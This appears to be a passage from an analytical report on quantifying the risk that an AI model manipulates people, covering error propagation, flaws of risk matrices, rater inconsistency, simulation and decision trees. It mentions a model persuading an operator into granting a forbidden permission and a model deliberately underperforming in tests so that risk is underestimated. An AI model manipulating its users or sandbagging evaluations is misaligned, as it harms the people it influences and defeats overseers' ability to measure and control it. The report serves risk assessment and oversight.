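Developers sometimes also argue that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available. Google DeepMind considers this when deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable. The argument makes sense for a public chatbot, whose users could easily switch to another. It doesn't work for the memo or the voice assistant, because another company's model won't reach those executives or that operator unless their organisation allows it.

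## Does uncertainty make the score misleading?

The voice assistant's expected harm of 0.28 is the product of five inputs: the model's ability to get someone to act, the channel multiplier, the contact time, the number of people and the severity of the harm. A scorer can look up the planned contact time and the audience size but has to estimate most of the other inputs, and the errors in those estimates multiply. These errors can make the absolute score nearly meaningless but still leave much of the ranking unchanged.

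### How errors combine

Suppose each of the five inputs has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the scorer's best guess. For a best guess of 30, that range is 10 to 90. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, so the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the best guess.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. When independent errors add up, their variances add, so the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Five equally uncertain inputs have √5 times the spread of one, and converting back from logarithms gives

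$$3^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 11.7$$

The true score then has a 90 percent chance of lying within a factor of about 12 of the estimate. For the voice assistant, that range is 0.024 to 3.3, so the scorer can't tell whether the task is under the limit of 0.05 or more than 60 times the limit.

The factor is only 12 because independent errors partly cancel. If all five errors go in the same direction, the factor is $3^5$, or 243. Even a correlation of 0.5 between every pair raises it to about 70. Someone keen on a project could easily underestimate several inputs at once, so independence is an optimistic assumption.

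Uncertainty also raises the expected harm itself. Multiplying five best guesses gives the median, the value that the true score is equally likely to fall above or below. Expected harm is a mean, and a few very high possibilities pull the mean up. For a lognormal quantity,

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here $\sigma$ is about 1.49, so the mean is about three times the median, and the voice assistant's expected harm is nearer 0.85 than 0.28.

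If every task is about equally uncertain, this correction leaves their order unchanged, but a poorly understood task needs a larger correction. An input known only to within a factor of 100 has a mean about 50 times its median. That figure depends on extreme values that nobody has observed and that may be impossible, since a probability can't exceed one.

In practice, some inputs are more uncertain than others, which helps the scorer decide what to investigate. If one input is known within a factor of 10 and four are known within a factor of 3, the result is known within a factor of about 24. Narrowing the worst input to a factor of 3 cuts this to 12, while removing all the error from one of the others only cuts it to 20.

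### Ranking suffers less than level

When one model would do every task, an error in its ability raises or lowers all the scores together and drops out of any comparison between two tasks. That leaves four uncertain inputs for each task, or eight errors in the comparison. With each input again known within a factor of 3, the logarithm of the ratio between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.89. The chance that the higher-scoring task is truly riskier is then

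$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln R}{1.89}\right)$$

where $R$ is the higher score divided by the lower one and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Ratio between two scores | Chance that the higher-scoring task is truly riskier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 22 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

A twofold difference in score is therefore weak evidence that one task is riskier than another, and a tenfold difference is fairly good evidence. The memo scores 0.063 and the chatbot 0.05, which gives about a 55 percent chance that the memo is riskier, so a scorer should treat the two tasks as tied.

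The cancelling helps most when ability is the least certain input. If every task had its own ability error of a factor of 3, the chance of ranking the two tasks correctly would fall only from 89 percent to 86. But if the scorer knows the hourly chance of a harmful act only within a factor of 100, which may be more realistic, the score is uncertain by a factor of about 160 either way, while the chance of ranking the tasks correctly is still 89 percent.

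An error in estimated ability cancels only partly if it is larger for some channels than for others, or if the model has to persuade two people. The percentages also hold only if the scorer had no prior reason to expect the tasks to carry similar risk. If experience suggests that most tasks carry about the same risk, a large gap in scores is more likely to be a mistake. For the same reason, the highest-scoring task out of forty probably ranks first partly because its inputs were overestimated.

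### What went wrong with risk matrices

The best-developed criticism of risk scores concerns risk matrices. A risk matrix is a table of likelihood against severity, with a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Organisations use them in fields from highway construction to counterterrorism. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10 percent. One reason is that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem called range compression.

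A matrix can even rank hazards worse than chance when the more likely ones tend to be less severe. Suppose a matrix splits both scales, each running from 0 to 1, at 0.5, and rates a hazard low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if only one is. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets a low rating, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 gets a medium rating, but its risk is only 0.065. If the two values always add up to 0.75, every hazard rated medium is less risky than every hazard rated low.

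Manipulation tasks tend to have this pattern because people with a lot of authority are few and busy. The memo has three powerful readers for three hours each, while the chatbot has 100,000 users with almost no authority. Cox's worst case is therefore realistic for anyone who sorts such tasks with a matrix.

Expected harm avoids the reversal by multiplying the quantities themselves, but its severity scale still gives a range of severities the same rating. If each step is ten times the last, a rating of 100 covers severities from about 32 to 316 units. Even a rater who always picks the right step can be wrong by a factor of about 3.

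*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. One example, from Cox and colleagues, compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. The standard rates the first leak medium risk and the second high risk, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

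Some of the problems Krisper describes come from doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings, which isn't part of calculating expected harm. Others apply to any score. Scorers can leave out an important factor, overlook correlations, or choose whichever definition suits them. For instance, a car safety standard lets analysts measure exposure to a hazard by how often it occurs or by how much of the operating time it takes up, and Krisper warns that switching between the two could change the result entirely. Someone scoring manipulation can similarly choose between counting hours and counting conversations.

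Krisper belongs to a group that is developing a quantitative tool, and the paper is too generous to such methods. A probability can be on a proper numerical scale and still be made up. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of 30 petroleum engineering papers that use matrices, concludes that some of the flaws of matrices can be corrected.

### How people read and assign ratings

A sound score can still mislead its readers. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, with two randomised experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered questions about hypothetical floods. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly on average, not significantly better than people who read a short text, who averaged 7.2.

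The second experiment varied the labels on the scales. Everyone learned that each level was five times greater than the one below, but some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The first group got 7.6 questions right and the second 10.4. The advantage remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the larger numbers off the scale.

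The best design combined these labels with cells that grow as the risk increases, and people who used it got about 11 of 18 questions right. The Winton Centre's leaflet about the research, *Which risk should I fix?*, presents this as a success and notes that the UK used the shape in its 2020 risk register. The design is an improvement, but people who used it still got about seven questions wrong.

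Even experts may misread logarithmic scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56 percent of ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93 percent for ordinary scales. Anyone who adds up logarithms to rank tasks should therefore convert the result back to an ordinary scale before showing it to executives, who are more likely to understand "ten times the expected harm" than a score of 3.5 against 2.5.

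People also disagree when they assign the ratings. Software security offers a good test, because thousands of professionals use the same scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate written descriptions of flaws. The scheme asks raters whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws analysed on this question, about 60 percent of raters gave one answer and 40 percent the other.

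Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68 percent of these participants put at least one flaw in a different severity category. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed category. More years of experience didn't make raters more accurate. One participant admitted to picking an answer just to bring the score down to a level that seemed right.

These results probably overstate everyday disagreement. Wunder and colleagues chose questions they already suspected of causing trouble, and raters usually know more about a flaw than a short description contains. But manipulation scores have no official documentation, worked examples or community of experienced users, so their raters may well disagree more. If each step on the severity scale is ten times the one below, a one-step disagreement changes the score tenfold.

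### Errors outside the ranges

The calculations so far assume that the stated 90 percent ranges contain the true value 90 percent of the time. People usually make such ranges too narrow, and the national security officials in Friedman's study were overconfident in their judgements. If the ranges contain the true value only half the time, the product of five inputs is uncertain by a factor of about 400 instead of 12, and the chance that a task scoring ten times as high as another is actually riskier falls from 89 percent to 69 percent.

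Wider ranges are only a partial remedy, because past trials can't show how well a future model will persuade. A new model may be able to do things that no tested model could, such as coordinating what it tells several colleagues over months. A scorer can at least put a rough number on this. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is 20 times as able as the trials suggest, and a 90 percent chance that the trials are right, its expected ability is

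$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.9$$

times the measured figure. While the probabilities of harm stay small, one unlikely possibility therefore nearly triples every score.

A model that deliberately underperforms in tests has the same effect. Murray and colleagues call weak testing a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk. They expect that if modellers represented it explicitly, its estimated probability would influence the result more than any other input.

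Forty scoring errors with a common cause are worse for an organisation than forty independent ones. If the errors are independent, some scores will be too low and others too high, and the total may still be about right. If the model hid its ability, all forty scores are too low. The ranking could still be useful, but the organisation would have accepted far more risk than it intended.

Some harmful routes never enter the calculation. The hospital teams in Shebl and colleagues' study missed some kinds of incident altogether, and no uncertainty range around the risks they listed would have covered those. Touzet and colleagues write that laboratory tests are unlikely to settle how an AI system will behave elsewhere or interact with its users, because developers make models by fitting billions of internal values to data without a blueprint of how the result works.

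### Simple formulas and human judgement

A person who decides without a score faces the same uncertainty, so the useful comparison is between a rough formula and unaided judgement. Psychologists have studied this comparison for decades.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed research on predicting numerical outcomes, such as students' grades. A "proper" linear model adds up several measurements, weighted to give the best predictions in existing data. Such models predicted outcomes better than experts' intuition did. More surprisingly, so did "improper" models, including ones that gave every measurement the same weight.

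One of Dawes's examples is a rule that predicts a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In one set of data that Harford (2026) describes in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often, so the rule was right about 40 of the 42 couples.

Equal weights work well partly because moderate errors in the weights have little effect on the score. If the ideal formula gives one measurement twice the weight of another, and the two are uncorrelated and on the same scale, an equal-weight sum still has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal one. Fitted weights can also reflect chance patterns in a small sample. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a passage quoted by the blogger John D. Cook, says that equal weights are often better than fitted ones at predicting new cases.

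This supports a simple manipulation score that doesn't require adding the original ratings. Expected harm is approximately a product, and the logarithm of a product is the equal-weight sum of the logarithms of its factors.

The support weakens because nobody has outcomes to check the score against. Dawes could compare predictions with grades, but no organisation has a list of past tasks showing which ones led a model to manipulate someone into causing serious harm. Without such a list, a scorer can't confirm that each input belongs in the formula, or even that it has the right sign. In the example above, giving the less important measurement the wrong sign reduces the correlation with the ideal formula from 0.95 to 0.32. Contact time could easily be given the wrong sign if people who work with a model for months learn to distrust it.

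Dawes's evidence also concerns ordinary outcomes across many cases. A rule can predict most students' grades well and still miss the one student who drops out. A manipulation score has to be right about rare, severe cases, and average accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on those.

Consistency carries over, because a formula combines the same inputs in the same way every time, regardless of who is impatient or whose project it is. But people may still choose the inputs inconsistently, as the repeated CVSS ratings show.

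A second reason to score is that it exposes assumptions to criticism. Two managers who call the memo "fairly risky" and "acceptable" may not know what they disagree about, but if one writes down a 0.02 percent chance of a bad approval and the other 2 percent, they can compare reasons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) argues that numbers let people refine their estimates together in a way that purely qualitative assessments don't.

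To test whether reviewers notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, after secretly replacing three with false estimates and false reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test had only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of incident data. It's doubtful that anyone could spot a false value for the hourly chance that an operator grants a dangerous permission.

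Most of the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues likewise considered the system useful even though they knew it was inconsistent. One explained, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." A manipulation score can be useful in the same way at present, because listing who sees the output, for how long and with what authority is valuable even if the final number is poor.

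### Simulating the uncertainty

A scorer can report a distribution instead of a single number. In Murray and colleagues' method, experts first estimate each input separately, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. A computer fits a probability distribution to each estimate. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a value for every input and calculating the result thousands of times to produce a range of results.

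For a plain product of lognormal inputs, the square-root formula gives the same answer as simulation and can be worked out by hand. Simulation is useful when inputs follow other distributions, when probabilities approach one, or when several people must approve a decision.

A simulation can also preserve disagreement between experts. In each round, Murray and colleagues take all the values from one expert, chosen at random. If one expert puts the hourly chance for the operator at 0.001 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, the voice assistant's expected harm is 0.029 according to the first and 2.5 according to the second. Averaging the two gives about 1.3, which neither expert believes. A simulation that keeps them apart shows two clusters, one under the limit of 0.05 and one far above it, so the organisation can see that the decision depends on which expert is right.

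Building one risk model can take a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question. An organisation with forty tasks could reduce the work by eliciting the shared inputs once, such as the model's ability and the channel multipliers. Murray and colleagues also had language models play the experts, which takes much less work, but an untrusted model shouldn't help estimate its own risk.

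They also acknowledge technical limits. Their estimates describe uncertainty about average values, so the estimates probably understate risks in which rare events cause most of the damage. The estimates also leave out some links between inputs, such as the likelihood that more attackers will try when attacks succeed more often.

A simulation can reflect only the input ranges chosen for it. Muhammad and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of ten vulnerabilities in CORTEX, their weighted-sum score for AI systems. The standard deviations were small, between 0.011 and 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of about 0.012. But the researchers had varied likelihood and impact by only 10 percent either way and given the five other inputs standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05.

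The result follows almost directly from those choices. Multiplying each of the five standard deviations by its weight, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root gives a combined standard deviation of 0.010, before counting any variation in likelihood or impact. If all five standard deviations were 0.2, it would be about 0.06. Prompt injection, which means tricking a model with hidden instructions, scores 0.756, above the 0.70 threshold for high risk. With the larger standard deviations, it would fall below that threshold about 17 percent of the time. The simulations also kept the weights and the formula fixed, though both are open to dispute.

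### Alternatives that need fewer numbers

A scorer can avoid estimating probabilities by ranking two tasks only when one is at least as bad on every factor and worse on at least one. For example, a memo with five readers is riskier than the same memo with three if any reader can approve the deployment alone. This ranking holds no matter how wrong the estimated hourly chance is.

However, this rule leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. If four factors vary independently, one of two random tasks is worse on all four only one time in eight. The rule can't rank any of the six pairs among tasks A to D. It works best for comparing versions of a single task, such as the voice assistant with and without the power to grant permissions.

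Decision tables and trees rank more tasks. Wunder and colleagues mention one for software flaws, called SSVC, which replaces the numerical score with a series of questions. A tree for manipulation could work like this:

1. If people see only a pass/fail signal, accept the task.
2. If one person can cause severe and irreversible harm alone, refuse it until a second person must approve.
3. If the model will often discuss decisions that the person controls, add precautions.
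4. Otherwise, accept it.

The tree accepts tasks A and D, refuses the memo in its current form, and adds precautions to the voice assistant. Nobody has to invent a probability, and the reason for each decision is clear. But the tree doesn't account for how many people are involved, and one wrong answer can turn a refusal into an acceptance, for example if someone overlooks the error messages on the engineers' screens.

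Cox's criticism also applies to tables. Krisper reproduces his finding that a three-by-three matrix with evenly divided scales has only one consistent set of low, medium and high ratings, in which one of the nine cells is high and five are low. A table that follows this rule separates extreme cases but does little to distinguish the rest.

The most cautious alternative is to assume that the model persuades everyone it reaches. The chatbot's harm is then 1,000 units (100,000 users at 0.01 each), the memo's is 100 and the voice assistant's is 10. Task A's is also 100 if even a pass/fail signal is enough to persuade. These figures don't depend on persuasion trials, channel multipliers or contact hours, so a model can't lower them by underperforming in a test. But every task scores at least 200 times the limit of 0.05, so the organisation would have to refuse them all.

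Worst-case reasoning is more useful for a few severe harms than for every task. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They think such guarantees are difficult to provide for AI because models are so opaque.

With manipulation, an organisation can avoid part of that difficulty by making the guarantee about its people and systems. If the operator's account can't grant the most dangerous permission, the model can't get that permission by persuading the operator. The organisation still has to consider whether the model could persuade someone who can grant it. It can use such barriers to prevent the worst outcomes and use the score to rank the remaining tasks.

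### Checking a score

The first check is to have two people score the same tasks without seeing each other's inputs. If they use the same ability figure and know the other four inputs within a factor of 3, their scores should be within a factor of about 6.6 of each other for roughly two thirds of the tasks. If their scores often differ by a factor of 20, the stated ranges are too narrow.

Agreement between raters is weaker evidence, because both may rely on the same misleading trial. Raters should keep written definitions open while they work, since people in the CVSS survey who consulted the official documents during their assessments were more accurate. Scoring a few tasks again after several months would show whether each rater is consistent.

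A scorer should also recalculate the result with different formulas and time curves. The next table shows the results for the voice assistant, using the invented chances from earlier of 0.01 percent per hour or 0.1 percent per conversation in live text. The capped rows assume that contact beyond the first ten hours, or the first ten conversations about access, adds no risk.

| How contact counts | Severity 1 | Severity 10 | Severity 100 |
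|---|---|---|---|
| 240 hours | 0.028 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Hours, capped at 10 | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 60 conversations about access | 0.069 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Conversations, capped at 10 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

The highest result is nearly 6,000 times the lowest, and eight of the 12 exceed the limit of 0.05. The versions aren't equally plausible, so this doesn't mean there is a two-thirds chance that the task is too risky. The next thing to find out is how much harm the operator can do. If the company confirms that the operator can do only one unit of harm, just one version still exceeds the limit, and only slightly. If the operator can do 100 units, every version exceeds the limit, whichever time curve is used.

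The last check compares the score with the results of a trial. For example, 100 operators might each spend ten hours with the voice assistant in a simulated workplace while the model tries to get them to grant a forbidden permission. At 0.01 percent per hour and a channel multiplier of 1.2, the score predicts 0.12 grants over the 1,000 hours. If that prediction were right, the chance of three or more grants would be less than one in 3,000, so the scorer would have to raise the estimate sharply if that many occurred.

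Finding no grants would be much less informative. When an event doesn't occur in $N$ independent trials, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is roughly $3/N$. For 1,000 hours, that is 0.3 percent per hour, 25 times the rate used in the score. Bringing the limit down to the assumed rate would take about 25,000 hours with no grants. Even then, people may act differently in a simulation.

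Trials can test a ranking more cheaply if they measure a harmless act that people do more often, such as approving an invented project. The scorer could predict that a memo will have 0.7 times the effect of a conversation and then measure both. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before studies of how much AI helps attackers. A scorer should do the same, because it's easy to change an uncertain input after seeing the results and conclude that the score was right.
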